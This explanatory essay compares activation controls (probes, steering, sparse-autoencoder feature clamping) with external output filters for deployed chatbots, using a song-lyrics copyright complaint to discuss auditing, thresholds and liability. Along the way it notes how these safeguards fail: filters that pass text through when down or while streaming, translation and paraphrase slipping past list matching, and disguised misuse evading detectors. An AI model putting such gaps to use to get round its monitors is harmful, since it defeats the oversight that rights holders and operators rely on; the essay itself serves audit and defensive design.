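# Activation controls and output filters in deployed AI models: inspection, failure records, updates after complaints, and liability

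## What the two kinds of control do and what an audit checks

Companies that offer chatbots built on language models nearly always add measures against unwanted output, such as instructions for making weapons or long excerpts from someone else's song. Courts and companies call any such measure a guardrail, but the mechanism matters a good deal to anyone who later checks whether it worked. An *activation control* operates inside the model, on the numbers the model computes while it processes text. An *output filter* is separate software that checks the text the model has produced and can block, replace or flag it before the user sees it. Both supplement the training that companies give their models to refuse certain requests.

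Both kinds of control are in commercial use. Google runs small detectors on the activations of its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Microsoft and Amazon offer output filters to businesses that build on their cloud services.

As a simple copyright example, suppose a music publisher discovers that a chatbot prints nearly all the lyrics of a particular song when a user asks for them, and writes to the company asking it to stop this. Larger disputes of this kind are already in court. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) covers a March 2026 motion in which Universal, Concord and ABKCO asked a federal court to find that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, infringed copyright in the lyrics to 499 songs, both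 by training on them and through Claude's output.

### One request, from prompt to user

When a user asks for the song, the chatbot's software cuts the request into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them using the tokens that came before. The list for one token at one layer is an *activation*, written h below. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) gives its length as roughly 3,000 to 8,000 numbers in models with seven or eight billion parameters. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the following token.

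Llama-3.3-70B is one of two open models on which Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested steering in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. It has 80 layers, so a 300-token reply involves about 24,000 activations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes activations as normally "used, then discarded". Unless the company arranges to save some of them, only the words of the song remain.

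An activation control acts inside this loop, at a layer its designers have chosen, on the tokens of the prompt, the reply, or both. An output filter acts after the model has produced tokens. Many companies also filter prompts before the model starts. Chatbots usually send a reply in pieces, and AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for filtering them in Amazon's service. In the default mode, the filter holds back each piece until it has scanned it, which adds some delay. In the other mode, the pieces go straight to the user while the scan runs in the background, and the filter blocks only what comes after it finds a problem, so the user could already have read a verse.

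According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request completes unfiltered if the filter is down or too slow, and the customer's software can detect this only by checking the returned data for an error message.

### Reading activations and changing them

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score. In its simplest form it computes

score = σ(w·h + b)

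where w is a list of weights as long as h. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b; the function σ then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. With a toy activation of two numbers, h = (2, 1), weights w = (3, −1) and b = −4, the total is 6 − 1 − 4 = 1 and the score is about 0.73.

The weights come from labelled examples. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons and half harmless. For the publisher's song, a company would presumably collect replies that reproduce the lyrics and replies that only discuss them.

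Each token has its own activation, so the designers also need a rule for combining many scores into one. Averaging over all tokens dilutes a short violation in a long text. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and then tested them on harmful requests inside very long prompts. A probe that averaged over the whole text missed 99% of these requests, while one that took the highest average over any short window missed 3%.

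*Steering* replaces the activation instead of scoring it:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a list of numbers that represents a direction, and α sets how far to push along it. A common way to get v is to take the average activations over examples that show some behaviour and subtract the average over examples that do not. The model's weights do not change. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) applied the idea to text. Researchers had earlier done something similar with image generators, for instance by shifting activations along a direction that corresponds to smiles. Feature clamping, which holds chosen internal features at a fixed value, is another form of steering.

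The two operations are closely related mathematically. Herbster and colleagues first trained a classifier of the form w·h + b to separate honest from dishonest replies, then rescaled its weights and used them as the steering direction. In the toy example, steering with v = (−1, 0) and α = 0.5 changes h to (1.5, 1) and lowers the same probe's score from 0.73 to 0.38. The score therefore depends on whether the probe is placed before or after the point of steering, and a company that logs only the score after steering has a record of the model only as corrected.

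For an audit, though, reading activations is very different from changing them. A probe doesn't change the reply. It produces a score that the company can store next to the text, and the company can decide separately what to do about a high score. Steering changes the activation, which affects every later layer and the next token, and that token becomes part of the input for all the tokens after it. The model produces only the steered text, so an auditor has no original draft to check for the lyrics.

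Researchers avoid this problem by running the model twice. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a run with α = 0 as the control and always picked the most probable token, so any difference between the two outputs came from α alone. Deployed chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so a second run after a complaint will differ from the first for reasons unrelated to steering unless the company saved the random seed and every other setting. Knowing v and α is not enough to determine what steering changed either, because the effect of a fixed vector depends on the activation it is applied to and on how the remaining layers process the result (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026).

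A partial remedy, which Herbster and colleagues also tested, is to steer a token only when its activation falls on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. Such a system already computes something very like a probe score for every token, so a company could log where the system intervened and how strongly, though the log would not recover the unsteered reply. Selective steering also did less damage to general capabilities than steering every token by the same amount, which made the model repeat itself in long conversations. An audit of steering therefore has to cover ordinary replies too, including ones that have nothing to do with songs.

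### Three forms of output filter

The simplest output filter compares the reply with a list of known texts. Microsoft offers one for protected material. Its documentation counts an excerpt of song lyrics as harmful if it is longer than 11 words or is a "substantial part" of the song. For news articles, the limit is 200 characters. Owners of text can request that their material be added. This kind of filter needs the song on its list and a matching method that tolerates small changes.

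A trained text classifier learns from examples rather than a list. Its developers label thousands of them as acceptable or unacceptable, and the classifier picks up whatever separates the two groups. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the policy behind the labels is never an input to the classifier. The classifier has to infer the policy from the examples, and developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. In the lyrics case, it might learn to recognize song lyrics in general, but it would have more trouble telling whether a particular song is still under copyright, since old and new songs can look much alike.

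The third form is a language model that receives a written policy together with the text and returns a verdict, often with its reasoning. OpenAI released two open models for this purpose in October 2025. A company can change the rules quickly by editing the policy, and a reviewer can read any reasoning the model gives. But the method is slow and uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI reported that such reasoning took up as much as 16% of computing power in some of its launches. It also observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than its policy-reading models.

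All three take text as input. If a company has kept the reply, the prompt and the right version of the filter, anyone with access to the filter can run the check again. A list will give the same answer every time, but a language model with a policy might not, because its output can vary from run to run.

### Thresholds and false alarms

Most of these controls produce a score, and the company has to choose the *threshold* above which the control acts. List matching also has a threshold, which is the number of matching words it allows.

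Suppose a control scores seven replies. Three are violations because they reproduce lyrics, and they score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The other four are harmless and score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.6, the control acts on two of the three violations and one harmless reply. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless cases in which it acts, is one in four, or 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 reduces that rate to zero but lets two of the three violations through.

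*AUROC* measures the quality of the scores before anyone picks a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs, and the harmful case scores higher in 10 of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. A perfect control would reach 1, and random scoring would give 0.5.

Real traffic has a different mix. Suppose that 100 out of a million replies contain protected lyrics, and that a control catches 90 of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It will also act on 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless replies, so fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,089 alarms will be correct. If the false-positive rate is 0.05%, the false alarms drop to about 500 and the share of correct alarms rises to 15%. A rate of 0.05% is achievable in at least one domain. Anthropic reported refusals on 0.05% of harmless queries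 over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, for a system that combines probes with a further classifier and mainly targets information about weapons of mass destruction. Because most alarms in the example are wrong at either rate, the number of alarms in a log is a poor measure of violations until somebody has read the replies.

A high AUROC can mislead because it averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would block too many harmless replies for any company to use. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a variant that gives weight to low false-positive rates, between 0.1% and 10%. Kramár and colleagues addressed the same problem when setting their threshold by counting errors on ordinary harmless traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

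A threshold also depends on the data used to set it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a probe's threshold did not carry over from one dataset to another, and that on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. An error rate from a company's own test set is therefore weak evidence of the error rate for its users, so an auditor would want the rate measured on real traffic.

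### Who audits, and with what access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI audit as a structured evaluation of how well models and methods meet specific requirements, intended to identify risks and improve transparency. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers a stricter kind, which third parties carry out with deep access to non-public information. It distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses a system's properties. If the company tells the publisher that it now blocks the song, checking that claim is verification. Measuring how often protected lyrics of any kind get through requires evaluation and far more data.

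The people who might do an audit would have different access. The company's own staff have the best access, but they also have a commercial interest in good results. An auditor the company hires gets what the contract allows, a regulator gets what it can legally demand, and an expert in a lawsuit gets what the court orders the company to hand over. An outside researcher or the publisher usually has only the public chatbot.

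The publishers' case against Anthropic gives an idea of the court's version. Judge Van Keulen, in a discovery order of March 25, 2025, told Anthropic to produce a statistically significant sample of Claude's prompts and outputs. It had to cover the time before and after the suit began, and each output had to stay with its prompt. The two sides then disagreed about the size. In the *Joint Discovery Submission re sampling protocol* (2025), Anthropic's side argued that a million records would capture events as rare as 0.01% of the total, with a relative margin of error of 20%. The standard formula for sample size agrees. For 95% confidence it is

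n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × E²)

and with a prevalence p of 0.0001 and a relative error E of 0.2 it gives about 960,000. (The 0.01% is the rarest event that such a sample can measure with that precision. It is no estimate of how often Claude printed lyrics.)

An expert can use samples like this to examine an output filter by running the filter on the same text. The samples contain no activations, so they do not include a probe's scores or the effects of steering unless the company logged them. Court powers also do not guarantee clear answers. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a hearing in autumn 2026 the judge in the case complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue.

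The technical terms for access come from software testing. An auditor with *black-box access* can send inputs to the system and study the outputs. An auditor with *white-box access* can also examine the weights and activations and retrain the model. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" for the range in between, and add "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, training data and the company's internal test results.

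Researchers disagree about how much of this an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the indispensable minimum, because repeated queries give concrete evidence of how the particular system behaves, whatever is inside it. Casper and colleagues argue, in effect, that this minimum is not enough, because an auditor working from outside cannot study a filter separately from the model it guards. If the publisher asks for the song again a week after its letter and gets a refusal, it cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model's training, steering, a probe that stopped the reply, or a filter that caught it at the end. These may respond quite differently when the next user words the request another way.

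White-box access to the model alone would not be enough for an audit, because the components of each control are stored in code and configuration files. These components are a probe's weight vector w, bias b and threshold, the steering vector v and its strength α, and an output filter's list, classifier or policy. To check an output filter, an auditor may need only those files and a supply of text. To check an activation control, the auditor also needs the model to recompute the activations, and the model is the asset that a company guards most closely.

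The publisher's letter raises four practical questions, and the answers depend on where the company has put its control:

1. Who can inspect the control, and what access do they need?
2. What record is left when the control fails and the lyrics reach a user?
3. How does the company change the control after the complaint, and how can anyone tell that the change worked?
4. What does the choice of control do to the company's legal responsibility for the lyrics?

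## The case for filters outside the model

People who prefer output filters usually argue first that filters are open to inspection, because a person can read both the text that goes in and the verdict that comes out. The publisher can check whether a filter would stop its song by submitting the lyrics and reading the verdict, and nobody has to hand over the model's weights or activations.

Microsoft already lets its customers do this, and the customer's language model plays no part in the test. Customers can paste text or code into a test page and run the check there. Software can also send the request over the internet, and each such request must name the version of the interface it uses. For code, the response shows whether there is a match, the licence of the matching code if Microsoft has found one, and the addresses of the matching files.

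Separation also makes a filter easier to move and replace. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents BloomScrub, a filter designed to remove long quotations from any model's finished replies. A company that rents its model from another firm can install such a filter itself, while an activation control needs access that usually only the firm running the model has. If the company later switches models, it can keep its list, policy and test cases. GitHub built a code-matching service for Copilot, its programming assistant, and later offered it through Microsoft's Azure cloud to developers who use other AI tools. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a software library that converts this OpenAI model's verdicts into a standard format for guardrails, so developers can swap guardrails with little rewriting.

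All this is an advantage, but testing the filter alone doesn't show how often lyrics reach users. That also depends on how often the model writes them and whether the chatbot's software sends every reply through the filter. A publisher that gets a "yes" from a test page still has to find out whether the chatbot uses that filter, with those settings, on all its traffic.

### Matching against a list

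Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built an early list-matching filter for language models under the name MemFree. Companies have other options now, but the method shows how such matching works:

1. Cut each work into overlapping sequences of ten tokens. A song of 300 tokens gives 291 of them.
2. Start with a long row of bits, all 0. Put each sequence through several *hash functions*, which turn a text into a position in the row. The position looks random but is always the same for the same text. Set the bit at each of these positions to 1. The resulting row is a *Bloom filter*.
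3. While the model is generating, take the last nine tokens plus the proposed next one, and look up the positions for that sequence. If any of the bits is 0, the sequence is not on the list. If all are 1, it probably is.
4. After a hit, give the proposed token a probability of zero and let the model choose another.

A simpler filter would wait for the whole reply and block it after a hit.

A stored sequence always produces a hit, because storing it set all its bits to 1. A sequence that nobody stored can also produce one, if other entries happen to have set the same bits. Suppose the row has m bits and the company has stored n sequences with k hash functions. Any particular bit is then still 0 with a probability of about e^(−kn/m), and a false hit needs k bits that are all 1. The false-positive rate is therefore about

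(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With 10 bits per entry and 7 hash functions, kn/m is 0.7 and e^(−0.7) is about 0.497. The rate is 0.503 to the seventh power, or about 0.8%.

MemFree used seven hash functions and accepted a false positive rate of about 1%. Ippolito and colleagues filled the filter from the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, but kept only sequences that occur at least ten times, because models are most likely to memorize repeated text. The filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, whereas one storing every sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. Ten thousand lookups took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

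At a false-hit rate of 0.8% per sequence, a wholly original reply of 300 tokens, which contains 291 sequences, has about a 91% chance of at least one false hit if the hits are independent. That rate is acceptable for MemFree, where a false hit changes only one token, but not for a filter that blocks the whole reply. One remedy is to use more memory. With 20 bits per entry and 14 hash functions, the rate falls to about 0.007% per sequence, and only about 2% of original replies of that length would contain a false hit.

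BloomScrub instead waits for a run of hits. It stores sequences of 25 characters and joins neighbouring hits into longer quotations, so a quotation of 50 characters takes 26 hits in a row. When a quotation reaches the limit, a second language model rewrites the reply and the filter checks it again. If long quotations remain after a set number of rounds, the system can refuse to answer.

Both systems greatly reduced exact copying. Without MemFree, a model with six billion parameters reproduced more than 12,000 of 30,000 test passages word for word. With MemFree it reproduced four, all of which appeared fewer than ten times in the Pile and so were not in the filter. Zhang and colleagues tested BloomScrub on a model they had trained on news articles to make it copy them. About 20% of its unfiltered replies contained a quotation longer than 100 characters, and BloomScrub cut this to 0.1% or less.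 With refusals switched on, no quotation longer than 50 characters got through.

MemFree is only partly outside the model because it has to change token probabilities during generation. BloomScrub doesn't need those probabilities, but it rewrites text with a second neural network, which an auditor would have to test.

An auditor can read the whole matching rule of a list filter. The sequence length, the hash functions and the limit fit on a page, and anyone can repeat the calculation by hand. The Bloom filter itself is a row of bits that nobody can turn back into a catalogue of songs. An auditor who brings the lyrics of a song can check whether they are in the filter, but needs the company's records of what went in to find out which other songs it covers. Because the filter can't be turned back into songs, a company can also give it to an auditor without giving away copies of the works.

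### Classifiers and written policies

An auditor of trained text classifiers, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, can read the rules and the labelled examples and check whether the labels follow from the rules. The auditor can learn far less from a classifier's weights. If the classifier lets the publisher's song through, the cause could be a vague rule, a wrong label or an unusual song, and nobody can tell which from the weights.

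A policy-reading model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, makes the written rules part of the running system. OpenAI developed the approach in an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. For lyrics, a company might write that the chatbot must not print more than one line of any song on an attached list unless the user supplied the text. A publisher's lawyer could read that rule and object to it, which is hardly possible with a weight vector.

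*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such policies as "transparent, inspectable, traceable, and accountable" and tests how well models apply them. Its benchmark has 1,000 conversations in ten domains, including intellectual property, with three policies for each conversation. The easiest policies contain about 16 independent rules. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expresses the rules through invented concepts that no model could have seen in training. The model has to name exactly the rules that the conversation broke, usually five to seven. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did this in 38.6% of cases at the easiest level, 2.0% at the middle level and 0.2% at the hardest. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, reached 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9%.

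The middle level most resembles copyright, where a rule against copying comes with exceptions for licensed works, expired rights and lawful quotation. The model's 2.0% score at this level makes the filter look worse than it would be in use, because naming every broken rule is much harder than deciding whether to block a reply. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same model one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions already sorted, its score rose to 42.3%. A company can get much of that improvement by running the check more often and organizing its policy well.

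OpenAI found the same kind of difficulty in its own tests. In its *Technical Report* (2025), the larger model gave the right verdict under all of several policies at once in 46.3% of cases, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The report also warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy being applied. An auditor can use the reasoning as a lead, but has to compare the verdict with the policy directly.

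### What GitHub and Microsoft offer

Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. In June 2022, GitHub added an option to block suggestions that match public code for 150 characters or more, ignoring spaces and line breaks, according to its *Preview* (2022). GitHub now compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of every public repository on its site. It refreshes the index every few months. Typically, less than 1% of suggestions match.

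Users can set Copilot to allow or block matching code, unless their organization makes the choice for them. If they block it, GitHub withholds any suggestion with a match or near match, though some Copilot products don't support this. If they allow it, they see where the code may have come from. For suggestions in the editor, GitHub logs a match only if the programmer accepts the suggestion. The log entry gives the time, the file where the programmer accepted it, and the licence and address of the matching code. GitHub does not check suggestions that the programmer has altered. In Copilot's chat, a notice under the reply links to the same kind of information about matches.

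GitHub produces these references only where blocking is switched off or unavailable, so customers who use the stricter setting do not have this fairly detailed record to show an auditor.

GitHub also explains that customers can check the logging by starting to type a common programming exercise, accepting the completion and looking for a new log entry. This tests the whole process, including the model, while Microsoft's test page tests only the matching.

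Microsoft's filter for text covers song lyrics, news, recipes and "selected web content", which is currently only webmd.com. All four categories apply to every request. For recipes, Microsoft accepts lists of ingredients and basic instructions, which have little or no copyright protection, but treats matches of 40 characters or more in anecdotes and creative descriptions as harmful.

The limits differ a good deal between systems:

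| Filter | Material | Length of match |
|---|---|---|
| MemFree, by Ippolito and colleagues | Text repeated in the Pile | 10 tokens |
| BloomScrub, by Zhang and colleagues | News articles | 50 or 100 characters |
| Copilot, by GitHub | Public code | About 150 characters |
| Protected material detection, by Microsoft | Song lyrics | More than 11 words |
| The same | News and selected web content | More than 200 characters |
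| The same | Creative prose in recipes | 40 characters or more |

Microsoft's check for protected material gives customers less information about text matches than about code matches. Microsoft's sample response for text shows only that the check detected protected material, so a company that receives it for a song lyric can't tell from the response which song matched or who owns the rights.

The code check has a different weakness. GitHub supplies the matching service, but Microsoft warns that the index contains nothing added to GitHub after April 6, 2023. Copilot could therefore find a match for a suggestion that copies newer code when Azure does not. An auditor who knows only the software version would miss this, and also has to ask for the index date.

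### Paraphrase, quotation and missing works

*SCOPE* (Zhang, Hu and Wan, 2025) argues that external lists and filters complicate deployment and can overlook paraphrase. It proposes feature clamping, which scored better than MemFree in the paper's tests. Translation is an even clearer problem for list matching than paraphrase. A French version of an English song shares almost no word sequences with the original, so the filter will miss it unless someone has listed the French text too.

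Ippolito and colleagues made much the same criticism of their own method, MemFree. When they counted near-copies as well as exact ones, the number of memorized passages as much as doubled. Models using MemFree sometimes produced near-copies without being prompted to, and Copilot's filter at the time also let some through.

*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) points out that judgements of copyright infringement can consider narrative structure, characters and the arrangement of creative elements, whereas the usual technical measures detect overlapping words or similar meaning.

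Defenders of filters can reasonably reply that a filter does not have to be a list. A policy-reading model can compare a reply with the plot of a novel, and it can be given plain-language instructions on what to look for. Defenders can also point out that controls inside the model have not solved the problem. *CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on two open models trained to memorize five old novels. On one model, an activation control reduced the replies that came too close to the books in meaning to one in 200, but it did so by refusing 84% of the questions about events in the plot, such as a request to describe Jonathan Harker's first meeting with Dracula. Alshehyari and colleagues conclude that selectively suppressing this kind of copying is still an open problem. Their benchmark did not include a filter that reads finished replies, so it is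 no evidence that a policy-reading model would do better.

How much paraphrase matters also depends on the material. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) notes that overlap in events and people is seldom a copyright problem for news, because copyright generally doesn't protect facts. Failing to catch paraphrase is a more serious gap for novels. Exact matching covers most of what the publisher asked for in its complaint about nearly complete lyrics.

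List matching also blocks text that people may lawfully use. Quoting twelve words of a song in a review exceeds Microsoft's limit, whatever the purpose of the quotation. Some names are also too long, such as Zhang and colleagues' example of "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which exceeds their stricter limit at 62 characters. Ippolito and colleagues checked human-written summaries of American bills against the MemFree filter and found at least one hit in 88.6% of the summaries. Some of these were random false hits, but others were the official names of statutes.

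A company can respond by raising the limit, leaving legal documents and other harmless sources off the list, or showing the source of a match instead of blocking it, as Copilot can. BloomScrub's rewriting model often left long names alone when it could not rephrase them. These measures don't settle what the limit should be. Researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they attribute it to memorization, since shorter matches can be coincidence (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*). Microsoft's limit for lyrics is less than a third of that. The two numbers serve different purposes, because a short line can be the most valuable part of a song whether or not the model memorized it. A published limit still gives publishers and critics a specific number to argue about.

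Building the list also requires a copy of every work on it. The publisher owns the lyrics and can supply them, much as rights holders supply reference files to YouTube's Content ID. Songwriters who have never heard of the filter get no protection from it. BloomScrub can run without the original texts once someone has built the Bloom filter, but building it requires them.

The hardest objection is that moving a control outside the model does not make the control's decisions explainable. A neural filter, such as a text classifier or a policy-reading model, may have billions of weights, and these are no easier to interpret than those of the model it guards. A linear probe is far simpler, with one weight for each number in an activation.

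An auditor can run cheap, repeatable experiments on a filter outside the model. The auditor can submit the same song with one line missing, with a credit added, or inside a review, and see when the filter's decision changes. The auditor can also run the same thousand cases before and after an update, without access to the chatbot's model. The results are good evidence of what the filter does, even when nobody can explain why it does it. When the filter matches text against a list, the auditor can also explain its decisions, which is a strong reason to use a list wherever the complaint concerns exact copying of a known work.

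## The case for controls inside the model

A filter that lists only a song's English lyrics misses a French translation. Inside the model, the two versions may look much more alike, because the activations that produce a translation have to represent the meaning of the original. A control that reads those activations could therefore respond to the content whatever the wording. It could also act before the text is generated, so users wouldn't see a verse before a scan had finished. It might even protect songs that aren't on any list, if copying looks much the same inside the model for different songs.

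Researchers have some evidence for these advantages, but it is much better for probes than for steering.

### Predicting a copy from the prompt

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ISACL*, tried to predict copying before a model had written anything. They gave five open models passages from well-known fiction and had each model continue them. They measured how closely each continuation followed the book's real next sentences, and labelled the closest as copies and the least close as harmless. Then they trained a small neural network to predict the label from the model's activations on the prompt alone.

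With only the top and bottom tenth of continuations, the network was right in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. With the top and bottom 30%, it was right in 71% to 92%, and the largest model gave the best result. A language model asked to guess from the text of the same prompts was right in only 50% to 56%. The activations evidently contain information about upcoming copying that is hard to get from the prompt's wording. For Llama-3.1-8B, the prediction took about 0.06 seconds, while writing the continuation and checking it against the book took 0.43 seconds.

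These figures overstate the probe's performance, because the researchers discarded the cases in the middle, which made up 80% of the easier test and 40% of the harder one. A deployed control would have to classify those too. The labels are also relative, so if a model seldom copies, even its closest tenth of continuations may contain little that a publisher would complain about.

The experiment provides little evidence about unlisted works because the researchers split the passages at random into training and test sets, so passages from one book could land in both. They also tried books published in 2025, but the model had not been trained on these and hardly reproduced them, so there were no copies to detect. Accuracy on the harder test rose to between 77% and 94% when the network could also use a database of the original texts, so the best version of this internal control needs much the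 same list of works as a filter does.

### Readable rules over trained detectors

A single probe gives a score without a reason. *GAVEL* is an attempt to do better, and Rozenfeld and colleagues present it as a basis for auditing. It breaks a violation down into what they call cognitive elements. Each element is a named topic or activity that a detector looks for in the activations, such as taxation, making a threat or telling the user to click on something. The paper uses 23 of them, and the system works as follows:

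1. A language model writes a few hundred short examples for each element. For threats, these are threatening sentences.
2. The model that the company wants to guard revises each example while the prompt tells it to think about the element. The system records the activations.
3. A neural network learns from these recordings to estimate, for each token, which elements are present.
4. A person writes rules that combine elements with AND, OR and NOT. A rule fires if the right combination has appeared within a set stretch of text, which in the tests was usually the whole conversation.

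Under the rule against phishing, for example, the system refuses if the model is creating content and the conversation also contains a directive to click, a directive to grant something, or personal information. A company can rewrite such a rule without retraining anything, provided it already has detectors for the elements the rule uses. Companies can also share rules and example texts, but each has to train the detectors for its own model.

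Rozenfeld and colleagues tested detectors for nine kinds of misuse on the open model Mistral-7B. Each kind had 100 test conversations with misuse and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. The AUROC was 0.98 or higher for all nine, and the false-positive rate was between 0% and 2%. The detectors added less than 1% to the time per token.

However, the paper's false-positive rate varies between tests. It was 8.8% on UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, so the system would interrupt about one harmless conversation in eleven. For harmless conversations that resemble e-commerce scams, it was 0%, 4% or 14%, depending on the experiment.

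The best evidence that the detectors respond to more than wording is a test in other languages. All training examples were in English, yet the system caught 86% to 98% of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin across four categories, with at most 2% false positives.

But a text filter that understands both languages could presumably do the same. GPT-4 did about as well as GAVEL on the ordinary English test conversations when it was told what to look for. In one series of tests where the researchers disguised the misuse, GPT-4 caught no more than 55% in any category, while GAVEL caught at least 86%. In another disguised series, GPT-4 caught 91% of tax scams and GAVEL caught 71%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a current model might read disguised text better.

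The rules are readable enough that an auditor could find two problems in minutes without running the model. The paper gives its phishing rule both in words and as a formula, and the two don't match. The words refer to a directive to grant something, but the corresponding element in the formula stands for a directive to provide something. Another rule fires whenever the model creates content and the topic is electoral politics, so as written it covers an impartial article about how to register to vote.

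The detectors are harder to inspect. A network with three recurrent layers learns each element from a few hundred generated sentences. When a rule fires, the system can show which elements it found at which tokens, but nobody can read from the weights why the detector found a threat there, or whether it would find one in a crime novel. An auditor would have to test it, as with any trained classifier. Testing "threat" and "taxation" separately is easier than testing one large classifier for tax scams, but a policy-reading filter offers much the same advantage, and an auditor can test it without the company's main model.

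None of the 23 elements concerns copying. A company could presumably add "reciting existing lyrics" and combine it with an exception for text the user supplied. The company would have to find out whether a detector could tell recited lyrics from newly written ones.

### Meaning or trigger words

A probe can learn the wrong thing from its examples. One way to check is with XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions, and concluded that the probes mainly learn trigger words and the way people phrase instructions.

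*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reported a more favourable result on the same set. Its probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best classifier that saw only the words reached 0.73. The result probably differs because these probes were trained on XSTest itself, where alarming words occur in both harmful and harmless prompts and so do little to distinguish them. On a second set by other writers, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the words alone. Probes can evidently detect something beyond the words, but much of what they learn is specific to the training set.

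To train a probe to detect copied lyrics, a company would need pairs of replies in the same style, one copied and one original. If it used songs and recipes instead, the probe could succeed by recognizing verse rather than copying.

Google's *AASE* (2026) trains probes on matched pairs of this sort, to separate the signal from topic and style. It applies the probes to company policies as well as harmful content, and for three such policies the AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00. On harmful content, the probes caught 88% of cases, while Llama Guard 3, a text classifier from Meta, caught 50%. The probes were also at least three times as fast. The 88% depends on a threshold that the designers can move, so the detection rates alone don't show which control is better.

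### How SCOPE suppresses features

*SCOPE*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses feature clamping to make the model less likely to produce the lyrics in the first place.

The obvious difficulty is knowing which numbers to change. A single number in an activation usually takes part in representing many unrelated things, and setting it to zero would disturb all of them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites the activation h as a much longer list z, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then turns z back into an approximation of h, written ĥ:

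z = f(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The function f sets small values to zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term measures the error in the reconstruction and the second adds up the sizes of the entries in z. The constant λ sets how much the second term counts. Each position in z is called a *feature*. The hope is that each feature stands for one thing, so that a designer can switch it off without disturbing the rest.

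SCOPE uses autoencoders that other researchers had already published, with about 16,000 features each. It has four steps:

1. Encode a collection of texts that stand in for protected works and a collection of general texts. For each text, keep the highest value that each feature reaches.
2. Score each feature by its AUROC, which here is the probability that its value is higher on a random protected text than on a random general one.
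3. While the model is generating, set the 1,000 top-scoring features to zero whenever they exceed a threshold.
4. Decode z, add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, and pass the result on to the next layer.

As an example of steps 3 and 4, suppose h = (2.1, 1) and the autoencoder finds two active features, each with the value 1, that contribute (1, 0) and (1, 1). Together they give (2, 1), which leaves an error of (0.1, 0). If the second feature is on SCOPE's list and exceeds the threshold, only (1, 0) remains. With the error added back, the next layer receives (1.1, 0).

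Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using news articles from the NewsQA dataset and books from the BookSum dataset. Each model received the first 200 tokens of a text and continued it. The researchers compared the result with the original continuation by similarity of meaning, overlap between near-duplicates, and the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. They combined these measures into a win rate.

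| Model and texts | Unmodified model | MemFree | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, news | 12.9% | 64.5% | 71.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, books | 6.8% | 49.0% | 70.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, news | 16.3% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, books | 8.7% | 54.8% | 68.5% |

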